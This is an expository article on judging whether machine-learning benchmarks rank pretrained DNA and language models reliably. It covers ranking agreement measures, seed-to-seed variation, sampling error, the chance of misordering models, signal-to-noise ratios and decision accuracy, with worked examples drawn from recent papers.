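# Checking whether a machine-learning benchmark is valid and stable enough to rank pretrained models

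## What a benchmark must do to rank pretrained models

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that its developers first train on a large, general dataset and then apply to particular tasks. In the first stage, the model mostly learns to predict missing data. A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word in web text, and a DNA model may fill in short stretches of genomes that its developers have hidden. People almost always want the model for other tasks, such as answering science questions or finding the stretches of DNA that regulate genes. To measure how well it does these tasks, they score it on a *downstream dataset*, a collection of examples with known answers.

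A *benchmark* is one or more such datasets together with a fixed way of testing and scoring. Ordering several models by their scores gives a ranking, which people use to pick a model or decide what to train the next one on. DNA researchers have little else to go by. A person can judge a language model's paragraph by reading it, but not a string of A, C, G and T, as Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *In Search of Lost DNA Sequence Pretraining*, which screens DNA datasets for their fitness as tests. A ranking based on a poor dataset looks just as authoritative as one based on a good dataset.

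### Three ways to get a score

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train the model on examples from the downstream dataset, which adjusts its weights to suit the task. Another method takes less compute and leaves the weights frozen. The evaluator runs each example through the model and trains a small classifier on the outputs alone. Tang and colleagues tested their DNA models this way, using a small convolutional network as the classifier.

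*Prompting* involves no further training. The evaluator gives a language model the question as text, either without solved examples (zero-shot) or after a few (five-shot, if there are five). For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator often takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, rather than having the model write one.

Prompting shows how a model performs as released, so a model whose training happened to include many exam questions may have an advantage on an exam. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes comparing "model potential" instead, by giving every model the same fine-tuning for the benchmark before testing it.

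### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Two numbers are in common use for this. Kendall's τ (tau) works by pairs. Take every possible pair of models, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D). If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed rankings score −1. A score of 0 means that half the pairs are in the same order in both rankings, which is the average for unrelated rankings.

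Spearman's ρ (rho) works by places. For each of n models, take the difference d between its place in one ranking and its place in the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squaring makes large jumps count heavily. If the first of four models drops to last and the others keep their order, half the pairs still agree, so τ is 0, but ρ is −0.2. Spearman's ρ also works on any two ordered lists, so evaluators use it to check whether a score climbs steadily as training goes on.

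Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, show that rankings can change greatly even when the questions stay the same. They took six Norwegian language models of 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that differed only in their pretraining text, and scored them on the same tasks under two set-ups. Differences between the set-ups included whether the model saw the answer options before choosing, and whether the score counted right answers or used the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The two rankings had a τ of −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models came out in opposite orders. The model that came first under one set-up came last under the other. The definition of a benchmark should therefore include how the models are tested.

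Different benchmarks also disagree, though less. Across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks, Zhang (2026) reports an average τ of 0.52 for models tested as released, which means that two benchmarks typically agree on the order of about three in four pairs of models. Rankings have been more consistent in image recognition. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a dataset called ImageNot, which researchers built to be as unlike the standard ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main network designs of the period on it from scratch, they got the same ranking as on ImageNet, although the accuracy figures did not carry over. Every design in that experiment had the same training data, whereas language models are trained on whatever data their makers chose, which may explain much of the disagreement between their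 rankings.

### Two uses of a ranking

Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guidebook from a team at the AI company Hugging Face, distinguishes people who are building a model from people who are choosing a finished one for a job. Suppose a developer building a model has two candidate collections of training text and can afford one large training run. The developer would usually train a small model on each collection, then use the collection that produced the higher score for the large run. Nobody will use the small models themselves, so their ranking matters only as a forecast of which collection will produce the better large model.

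In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how well a benchmark's results on small models predict the order of larger ones. They used models from *DataDecide* (2025), a project that trained models of several sizes on each of 25 collections of text, and computed *decision accuracy*, the share of model pairs that the small-scale and large-scale results put in the same order. Decision accuracy is Kendall's τ on another scale, where a τ of 0 corresponds to 50%, the level expected by chance. When models of 150 million parameters were used to predict the order at 1 billion, decision accuracy was 93% on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, and 55% on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations.

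A benchmark that forecasts well can still be useless for choosing among finished models, because strong models all score near the top. Open Evals lists ARC among older reasoning datasets that have become too easy and whose questions have, in some cases, ended up in training data. It recommends keeping them only for trial runs and for tracking a model through pretraining. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the extreme example of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Current methods reach about 99.87% on it, which leaves almost no room to tell good methods apart.

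A benchmark can also have the opposite problem, where models score too close to chance to be ranked. *Chance level* is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. If the number of options varies, it is the average of one divided by the number of options, taken over all the questions. For written answers, evaluators usually set it at zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on an open family of language models, describes a 1-billion-parameter model that struggled to rise above chance on several multiple-choice benchmarks after its first stage of pretraining. One was MMLU Pro, a hard knowledge test with a chance level of 10%. If a developer ranked training recipes by such scores, the order would be mostly luck. Yet MMLU Pro separates stronger models well. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later generation of the same family, gives scores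 from 20.8% to 50.3% for twelve pretrained models, including the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

Yes/no questions need a further precaution. If 60% of the right answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 60%, ten points above chance, without having learned anything about the questions. Olmo 3 reports that models tended to swing between the more common and less common answers on such benchmarks, and it removed some of these benchmarks from its collection for that reason.

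Base Easy and Base Main are separate suites for decisions at different model sizes. Base Easy is for decisions based on models with fewer than about 1 billion parameters. It scores a model by the probability it gives to the correct answer, which can rise while accuracy is still at chance. Base Main is for decisions about the final, full-size run. *DataDecide* similarly warns that its ten tasks suit its range of model sizes and that a larger target would call for different ones. Whether a benchmark is good therefore depends on how large the models are and what the ranking is for.

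### Two models half a point apart

Suppose an evaluator tests two DNA models, A and B, on a downstream dataset, training a small classifier on top of each. A scores 71.5% and B scores 71.0%. Is A the better model?

It depends first on whether the models would stay in the same order with a new *seed*, the number that determines the classifier's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. So the evaluator repeats the test with two more seeds. A now has scores of 71.5, 70.3 and 71.2, and B has 71.0, 71.6 and 70.7. B now has the higher average, 71.1 to 71.0. The *standard deviation*, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, is about 0.6 points for A and 0.5 for B. That is about as large as A's lead in the first run. Three runs give only a rough idea of the scatter, but they are enough to show that a single run can't reliably rank these two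 models.

With prompting there is no classifier to retrain, and most of the randomness comes from pretraining. Measuring it takes far more compute than retraining a classifier. To do so, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders.

Suppose that many more runs do put A half a point ahead of B. The evaluator should still check whether a model with no pretraining would score as well, by training an ordinary small network on only the dataset's own examples. If that network gets 74%, it beats A without any pretraining on genomes. The task may be easy enough to learn from its own examples, or the labels may follow some crude pattern. Either way, the half point between A and B is weak evidence about which model's pretraining was better, though anyone who simply needs the task done can use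 the small network. If the small network gets 60% instead, pretraining adds eleven points on this dataset, and a difference between two pretrained models could reflect the quality of their pretraining.

The last check is whether more pretraining raises the score. If versions of A trained on a tenth, a third and all of the pretraining data scored 68, 70 and 71.5, that would suggest that the dataset registers improvements in pretraining. Scores of 71.6, 71.2 and 71.5 would suggest that the amount of pretraining probably doesn't explain the difference between A and B on this dataset. But scores can stay flat even when the dataset is sound, because the task may need only a little pretraining or the extra data may be irrelevant to it.

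A good result on one of these questions does not guarantee a good result on the others. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every benchmark item will get the same score with every seed, so its standard deviation across seeds is zero, but its ranking is worthless.

Researchers outside genomics have arrived at much the same criteria. Open Evals describes how the FineWeb team, which builds open collections of training text, chose tasks in nine languages for its trial runs. The team wanted scores that were above chance, rose as training progressed, varied little between seeds and kept models in a consistent order. It compared scores with random guessing, which is much easier to beat than a small network trained on the task.

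### Two meanings of "validity"

Tang and colleagues call their seed test *stability* and the other two questions together *validity*. A dataset is valid in their sense if a pretrained model beats a simple linear classifier with no pretraining, and if scores rise, or at least do not fall, as the amount of pretraining data grows.

In measurement theory, a test is valid if it measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, calls this *construct validity*. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that they could not verify directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare a benchmark to an intelligence test. The models are the test takers, the examples are the test items, and people read the score as a sign of an ability they cannot observe directly.

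A dataset can be valid in one sense and not in the other. For example, a model might be able to answer a reading test's questions from general knowledge, without the passage. Pretrained models would beat any small network on such a test, and more pretraining would probably help, since it supplies more facts. The test would meet both of Tang and colleagues' conditions without measuring reading. Counting the Gs in a stretch of DNA, by contrast, is a good test of counting, but it fails their conditions because a linear model with no pretraining can get full marks. Calling the two conditions *pretraining benefit* and *scaling trend* avoids confusing the two senses of validity and leaves "construct validity" for its older meaning.

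Philosophers also disagree about what validity is a property of. Some say it belongs to the test, for instance because the ability being tested causes the scores. Others say it belongs to the conclusion someone draws from the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the second view but treat the two as compatible. The most modest conclusion is that a model will do about as well on new examples from the same source. This is justified if the test examples are numerous, independent of the models, and drawn independently from a single source. It is a much stronger conclusion that model A understands gene regulation better than model B, or that the large model should be trained on the data used for A. Each of these two conclusions needs its own further assumptions, and evidence for one may not support the other.

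## Measuring how much scores change from seed to seed

Model A's half-point lead over model B was in doubt because scores varied about as much from seed to seed. For n runs that differ only in their seed, with scores x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, the standard deviation is

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

The standard deviation of a model's scores across runs with different seeds is the benchmark's *seed variation* for that kind of model. It estimates σ, the standard deviation that an unlimited number of runs would show. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide which seeds to change and to pay for enough runs.

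### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Pretraining uses random starting weights (the *initialisation*) and a random data order, as does any later fine-tuning or classifier training. The split of the downstream dataset into training and test examples is usually random too.

Which sources of randomness to vary depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing between two finished DNA models will use those weights, so it is enough to retrain the classifier. A developer comparing two collections of training text by pretraining a small model on each has to repeat the pretraining, because the same text could have produced many different models. Retraining only the classifier would underestimate the noise, because every repeat would start from the same pretrained weights.

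Runs should differ only in their seeds, with the same training data, number of steps, settings such as the learning rate, test questions and prompt. If the model writes out its answers, it should always pick the most probable next word, because random sampling would add noise. An evaluator can change all the seeds together to measure the total noise, or one at a time to find its source. If the sources are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up. Standard deviations of 0.4 points from initialisation and 0.3 points from data order would give a total of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 points.

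It is best to measure seed-to-seed variation before running any other experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured it late. They were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek, and when accuracy did not improve, they spent several weeks building five more training sets. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions. Every effect they had attributed to better data or a better recipe was smaller than that 7.7-point spread.

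In the bad run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% in the other two runs, so part of the drop may have come from formatting rather than weaker reasoning. Runs that are far too noisy for one measure can still be steady enough for another. All three models reasoned in Greek, at a typical length of 132 to 152 words.

### Seed variation and sampling error

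The error bar that people usually attach to a benchmark score is a different quantity. It is the *sampling error*, which comes from having a limited number of test questions. If a model gets a proportion p of N questions right, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

and the 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 times that. For a model that gets 78.8% on a test of 100 questions, the standard error is 4.1 points and the interval is about ±8 points.

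Sampling error is how much a trained model's score would vary across different sets of questions, while seed variation is how much the score changes between training runs tested on the same questions. A small error of one kind doesn't mean the other is small. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of their Greek test at ±3.4 points, but the scores from their three seeds had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, or ±8.6 when also expressed as 1.96 standard deviations.

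When two models answer the same questions, some of the sampling error cancels, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. Seed variation doesn't cancel this way, since each model had its own training run. An evaluator who only wants to know which training recipe does better on this particular test can concentrate on seed variation, but claiming that the same recipe would win on new questions requires accounting for sampling error too.

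### The chance of putting two models in the wrong order

Suppose recipe A is better than recipe B, meaning its average score over unlimited seeds is higher by a gap g. Both recipes have the same seed variation σ, and their scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around their averages. The evaluator trains one model with each recipe.

The difference between the two scores has an average of g. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The evaluator gets the order wrong if the difference comes out below zero, and the chance of that is

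P(wrong order) = Φ( −g / (σ√2) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. If the two recipes have different seed variations, √(σ_A² + σ_B²) takes the place of σ√2.

With a true gap of 0.5 points and a σ of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(−0.71), or a 24% chance of picking the worse recipe. A gap of 1 point lowers that chance to 8%. Averaging over k runs of each recipe divides σ by √k, so with the 0.5-point gap, three runs each would lower the chance to 11% and ten runs each to about 1%.

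The g in the formula is the true gap, which nobody knows. Using the observed gap instead makes the result look safer than it is when the observed gap is partly luck. If the two recipes were equal and σ were 0.5, single runs of each would still differ by half a point or more 48% of the time.

### How many runs

To rank two recipes correctly 95% of the time, an evaluator needs at least 2(1.645σ/g)² runs of each, where g is the gap between their mean scores and σ is the standard deviation across seeds. That is six runs of each recipe if g equals σ, and 22 if g is half of σ.

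Demonstrating a difference to a sceptic takes more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level:

n ≥ 2( (1.96 + 1.28)σ / Δ )²

With their σ of 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 seeds per configuration to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources to run even 11 seeds per configuration.

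Both formulas need a value for σ, and a few runs estimate it badly. If scores are normal, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% interval for σ as a multiple of the estimate s:

| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.3 × s |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.9 × s |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.8 × s |
| 20 | 0.76 × s | 1.5 × s |

For the Greek runs, the interval goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points. In the earlier example of two DNA models, model A had a standard deviation of about 0.6 over three seeds, so its σ could be between 0.3 and 3.9. If both models have the same σ and the true gap is half a point, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is 14% at the low end of that range and 46% at the high end. Three seeds are enough to show that a dataset's scores vary by several points, but they can't show that its scores are stable.

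An evaluator testing many models on the same dataset can estimate seed variation more precisely by pooling results across models, even with few runs of each. Ten models with three seeds each supply 10 × 2 = 20 degrees of freedom, the same number as 21 runs of one model. Averaging the ten variances and taking the square root gives an estimate of the standard deviation with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times its value. This only works if the models have similar seed variation, so it helps to check first that no single model accounts for most of the scatter.

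A useful report includes every run's score, the number of runs, the average, the standard deviation, and which seeds changed. The individual scores matter because a standard deviation of 4.4 could come from evenly spread scores or, as in the Greek case, from two similar scores and one much lower one.

### What repeated pretraining runs have found

Pretraining a language model many times to measure how much its scores vary is expensive, and for a long time few people did it at a realistic size. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had different starting weights but saw the same data in the same order. The team saved 21 checkpoints from each run and tested them on 13 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the standard deviation across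 the ten models at each checkpoint, then averaged the 21 results.

The table has nine of the 13 benchmarks. The last column applies the misordering formula to a true gap of one point.

| Benchmark | Questions | Seed variation (points) | Sampling error (95%, ± points) | Chance of a wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.93 | under 0.1% |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 | 1.99 | 4% |
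| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 6% |
| SocialIQA | 1,954 | 0.55 | 2.21 | 10% |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 12% |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 19% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 21% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 26% |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 37% |

For models like these, a one-point gap on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, almost certainly reflects a real difference. On COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, using a one-point gap to pick the better model is not much more reliable than guessing.

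Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed variation is generally well below the 95% interval. Part of that difference arises because they compare one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. If the standard deviation is also multiplied by 1.96, seed variation is larger than sampling error on five of the 13 benchmarks. All five have more than 3,000 questions, and HellaSwag is the only benchmark of that size where sampling error is larger. Adding questions reduces sampling error, but scores on a large test can still have a lot of noise from training.

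Averaging over checkpoints also hides how the standard deviation changes during training. At the end of training, it was 0.12 on HellaSwag and 1.75 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The HumanEval figure is probably higher at the end because early checkpoints solve almost no problems, so their scores can't differ much. The final standard deviation is the relevant one for comparing finished models, though it is calculated from only ten scores.

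*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) adds ten more runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, this time on 140 billion tokens and with both the starting weights and the data order changing. The seed-to-seed variation is very close to the 2024 results on HellaSwag (0.18 points), PIQA (0.44) and ARC Challenge (0.85), but higher on TriviaQA (0.84) and on the knowledge test MMLU (1.10, against 0.57). The 2024 models still scored at about chance level on MMLU in its standard format, so their figure is a poor guide to models that can do the test.

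In the 2025 work, the average over all ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.24 across seeds. If the noise on each benchmark were independent, the benchmarks' individual standard deviations would imply 0.26. So a seed that scored unusually high on one benchmark did not generally do so on the rest, and averaging removed most of the noise.

The researchers used these standard deviations to judge models trained for ten times as long, because repeating the long runs would have taken too much compute. They warn that the standard deviations may differ for the longer runs. In those runs, their method for choosing pretraining documents beat an established one by 1.7 points on average. If that were the true gap, the average score's standard deviation across seeds would have to be three times larger for single runs to have even a 5% chance of reversing the order. A second version of the method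 led by 0.2 points. If that were the true gap, single runs would get the order wrong 28% of the time, even with the original standard deviation.

Smaller models can be noisier. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that changing the starting weights or data order can swing accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Academic groups often compare architectures at this size, and Allen-Zhu argues that many published gains of about 2 points are luck. Unlike a standard deviation, the swing between the best and worst runs grows with the number of runs. It averages 1.7 standard deviations for three runs and 3.1 for ten, so anyone who reports a range should also give the number of runs.

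Normal curves also don't account for runs that go wrong. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the starting weights and the composition of the data batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent from seed to seed. To look for exceptions, they took the four tasks on which all the models beat chance and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. They found two, both at 410 million parameters, and these were the only two runs whose training loss had suddenly spiked. A developer who drew one of them could reject a good recipe. The misordering formula would not have warned of this, but checking the loss curve might have.

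Even runs with the same accuracy can disagree about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ (kappa), which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. κ settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, that means two runs give the same answer to roughly 62% of questions. The differences mostly cancel out in the total score, but it would be a mistake to read much into which questions one run got right and another got wrong.

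### Changing the train/test split

If the evaluator trains a classifier or fine-tunes a model on the downstream dataset, the division into training and test examples is one more source of luck. The remedy is to draw several random splits, train and test on each, and average the scores. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, study how much this helps. The variance of the average over K splits is

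Var = σ₁² / K + τ(K − 1) / K

where σ₁² is the variance of the score from a single split and τ (tau, here unrelated to Kendall's) is the covariance between the scores from two splits. The covariance arises because all the splits draw on the same examples. As K grows, the first part vanishes and the variance approaches τ. Further splits can't get below that floor, which only a larger dataset would lower.

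An old approximation sets τ equal to σ₁² times the share of examples in the test set. With a fifth of the examples in the test set, five splits would leave 36% of the original variance and twenty would leave 24%, but no number of splits would bring it below 20%. By this estimate, using more than about five splits has little benefit.

Eve and colleagues found that adding more splits often does help. On tissue scans and text fine-tuning tasks, twenty splits reduced the error as much as using up to about 11 times as many test examples in a single split. The benefit depended on the learning method, so an evaluator can't count on a factor of 11. By design, the factor covers only the error from having few test examples, not the variation in quality between trained models. Averaging over splits reduces the effect of that variation too, because each split involves a new training run.

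For ranking, every model should get the same splits, so that an easy or hard split affects all of them alike. Repeated splitting suits the small datasets common in biology and medicine. It doesn't measure pretraining noise, because training on every split starts from the same pretrained weights, and it has no use in prompting. Scores averaged over several splits also aren't directly comparable with published scores from one fixed split.

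### Using the last checkpoints of a single run

To avoid repeated pretraining, Heineman and colleagues asked whether score changes between checkpoints of a single run could be used to estimate seed variation, since developers usually save the checkpoints anyway. Scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next even late in a run. In one 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints.

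The test used ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, it compared the standard deviation of scores across runs with the standard deviation across the last checkpoints of a run, both divided by the average score. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between seeds. The R², the share of the differences between benchmarks that a straight-line relationship accounts for, was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. Estimating seed variation from checkpoints saves a lot of compute, since training the twenty models took 23,000 GPU hours.

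This is good evidence that checkpoint noise can be used to sort benchmarks into quieter and noisier ones, but weaker evidence about the size of σ. If seed variation were twice the checkpoint noise on every benchmark, R² would be 1, yet the checkpoint figure would be half the σ that the misordering formula needs. The comparison also averaged each run's scores over its last 20 checkpoints before measuring the difference between runs. This smooths out most of the jumps between checkpoints, whereas a developer who compares two final checkpoints faces both kinds of noise.

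The checkpoints of one healthy run don't reveal the occasional run that fails, such as the two 410-million-parameter outliers, or any noise from a classifier, a data split or the choice of prompt. If the score is still rising, the standard deviation across checkpoints will include some of that progress as well as noise.

The number of checkpoints also matters. Heineman and colleagues took 30 checkpoints from a 7-billion-parameter run, treated the standard deviation of their scores as the true value, and checked how often smaller random samples came within 20% of it. Samples of five usually fell outside that range. Samples of 20 were good enough for 34 of the 39 benchmarks and benchmark averages. This result is somewhat optimistic because the 20 came from the same 30 checkpoints that defined the true value. The standard deviation of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution would fall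 within 20% of the true value a little under 80% of the time.

MMLU did much worse, with only 54% of the samples of 20 close enough. Even when the target was merely to be within 100% of the true value, samples of five succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% for almost every other benchmark. A single outlying checkpoint would explain this, because a random five out of 30 checkpoints leave out any given one 83% of the time. It is therefore sensible to plot the scores before calculating anything from them.

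### A comparison with five seeds on each side

Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a short example of the whole procedure in *ReScraper*. ReScraper is a small language model that turns raw web pages into clean training text. To test whether its text was better than that of a rival, UltraX, they trained five models of 400 million parameters on the text from each. The score was an average over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

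The five ReScraper models averaged 0.1539, with a standard deviation of 0.0039, and the five UltraX models averaged 0.1416, with a standard deviation of 0.0036. The gap of 0.0123 is more than five times its standard error, which is √(0.0039²/5 + 0.0036²/5), or about 0.0024. The 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.007 to 0.018, and a Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gives p < 0.001. The worst ReScraper run beat the best UltraX run. If the two texts were equally good, a complete separation in either direction would happen 0.8% of the time, in 2 of the 252 ways of dividing ten runs into two groups of five.

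If the true gap is 0.0123, even a single run of each would have had only about a 1% chance of giving the wrong order. Many other comparisons at this size are less certain. Yu and colleagues trained one model on the text from each remaining method, and the best two scored 0.1465 and 0.1461. If the true gap between those two were 0.0004 and seed variation were the same as in the five-seed test, one run of each would give the wrong order 46% of the time. ReScraper's single-run lead over the better of the two was 0.0069, for which the same formula gives a 9% chance of the wrong order. The five-seed test compared ReScraper with UltraX, which was only the fourth-best rival at 400 million parameters, so it does not settle whether ReScraper beats its closest rival.

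The seed test stopped there because larger models take much more compute. Pretraining one model took 26 GPU hours at 400 million parameters and 740 at 2.8 billion, so running five seeds for each of two corpora would rise from 260 hours to 7,400. At the two larger sizes, ReScraper led its closest rival by about 0.012, again on single runs. That lead is as convincing as the small-scale result if seed variation stays the same as models grow, which Yu and colleagues did not test. The lead at 1.4 billion parameters calls for some extra caution because they chose the final version of ReScraper from several candidates by its score at that size, and choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to favor a version that got lucky.

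## Comparing the differences between models with the noise

Low noise helps only if the models' scores differ by more than the noise. A benchmark on which every model scores 25% has no seed variation, but it can't rank the models. In the misordering formula, the chance of an error depends on g/σ, the true gap divided by the seed variation, so halving the noise doesn't make an error less likely if the gap halves too.

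*Signal* is how spread out different models' scores are on a benchmark, and a *signal-to-noise ratio* divides a measure of signal by a measure of noise. Researchers use the term "signal-to-noise ratio" for at least two quantities, one of which doesn't compare models.

### Two ratios with the same name

Madaan and colleagues divide the average score by the standard deviation across seeds:

ratio = x̄ / s

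Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, which describes how the FineWeb team picked its tasks in nine languages, uses a similar ratio. For each language, the team trained four extra models with different seeds on unfiltered web text. It calculated the standard deviation of their scores about every billion tokens, averaged these deviations over all of training, and divided the mean score by that average. The team assumed that unfiltered text gives more noise than cleaner text, which would make this a strict test. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the finished text collection, reports the same kind of ratio.

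The table applies the first formula to the final checkpoints of Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-parameter models. The last column subtracts the chance level from the average before dividing.

| Benchmark | Average score | Chance level | Standard deviation | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.08 | 25 | 0.12 | 608 | 391 |
| MMLU | 25.86 | 25 | 0.49 | 52 | 1.7 |
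| ARC Challenge | 39.71 | 25 | 0.87 | 46 | 17 |
| COPA | 78.80 | 50 | 2.04 | 39 | 14 |
| HumanEval | 11.89 | 0 | 1.75 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

MMLU, in its standard format, has a higher ratio than ARC Challenge and almost eight times that of HumanEval. Yet the models scored barely above chance on MMLU, while they solved about one in eight of HumanEval's programming problems. Random guessing on MMLU would have an even higher ratio of 68, because a guesser's score on its 14,042 questions averages 25 with a standard deviation of 0.37 points.

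MMLU would easily clear the minimum of 20 that Hugging Face set for this ratio, so the team's additional requirement of above-chance scores was useful. Subtracting the chance level from the scores solves that problem, but the ratio still measures how far a typical model is above guessing rather than how far apart models are. If every model scored 70 on HellaSwag, its ratio would stay in the hundreds.

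Two papers on smaller languages, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) for Portuguese and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) for Hindi, also divide the mean by the standard deviation, but across the checkpoints of a training run. If the standard deviation covers the whole run, it includes the model's improvement as well as the noise. A score that climbs evenly from 20 to 60 with no noise has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 11.5, which gives a ratio of only 3.5. A score that stays around 25 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a ratio of 50. The low ratios of improving scores may be why the Portuguese team counts anything above 4 as reasonable. Both teams also checked whether scores rose with training steps, and a flat benchmark would fail that check.

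Heineman and colleagues put the differences between models on top of the fraction. Their signal is the largest gap between any two models, divided by the average score of all the models. Their noise is the standard deviation of a model's last checkpoints, divided by the average of those checkpoints:

ratio = ( max |mⱼ − mₖ| / m̄ ) / ( s / x̄ )

Dividing by averages makes accuracy comparable with measures on other scales. If the two averages are about equal, they cancel, and the ratio is the largest gap divided by the standard deviation.

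Suppose four models score 25.2, 25.4, 25.5 and 25.9 on benchmark X, and 8, 11, 14 and 19 on benchmark Y. The standard deviation is 0.5 on X and 1 on Y. The mean-based ratio, which divides the mean score by the standard deviation, is higher for X (51) than for Y (13). The gap-based ratio, which divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the standard deviation, is higher for Y (11) than for X (1.4). Y is clearly the better benchmark for ranking these models, because their scores differ by much more than the noise.

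The gap-based ratio uses only the gap between the best and worst models, so a single terrible model can make a benchmark look good even if all the others are tied. The gap also tends to grow with the number of models compared, so two benchmarks' ratios are comparable only if they come from the same set of models.

### Decision accuracy

To find out whether a ratio is any use, researchers need an independent measure of how well a benchmark ranks models. Heineman and colleagues use decision accuracy, the share of pairs that small and large models put in the same order. Let s be the score of a small model trained on a *data recipe*, meaning a collection of pretraining text put together in a particular way, and m the score of a large model trained on the same recipe. Over the set P of all pairs of recipes,

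decision accuracy = (1/|P|) Σ 1[ sign(s_a − s_b) = sign(m_a − m_b) ]

The bracket counts 1 if the two signs match and 0 if they don't. Here is a small case with four recipes:

| Recipe | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 52 |
| B | 36 | 50 |
| C | 31 | 44 |
| D | 35 | 47 |

The small models give the order B, D, A, C and the large ones A, B, D, C. Of the six pairs, A–B and A–D come out in opposite orders and the other four agree, so decision accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Without ties, the two always have the same relationship:

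τ = 2 × (decision accuracy) − 1

A developer who trusted the small models would choose recipe B and score 50 instead of 52. If recipe A had scored 70, the decision accuracy would be the same, but the developer would lose 20 points. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) therefore gives a useful measure to accompany decision accuracy, *regret*, which is how far the recipes chosen with small models fall short of the best available recipe at full size.

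### The DataDecide models

Computing decision accuracy requires training large models on every recipe, including the bad ones, which a developer would normally never pay for. *DataDecide* provides such models. Its team trained models on 25 recipes at 14 sizes with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models and about 820,000 GPU hours. The recipes start from well-known collections of web text. Some leave out code or Reddit posts, some keep only the documents that a quality filter rates highest, and others mix two collections in different proportions.

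The models have from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 tokens per parameter. The "right" order is based on the 1-billion-parameter models' average results over three complete runs. Averaging matters because the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points for some recipes. At the smaller sizes, the team stopped the second and third runs early to save compute.

When the team ranked the 25 recipes by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tasks, about 80% of the 300 pairs came out in the right order, which is a τ of 0.6. Individual tasks differed enormously. ARC Easy gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target models' compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, rankings were much better than chance only when they came from partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter target models.

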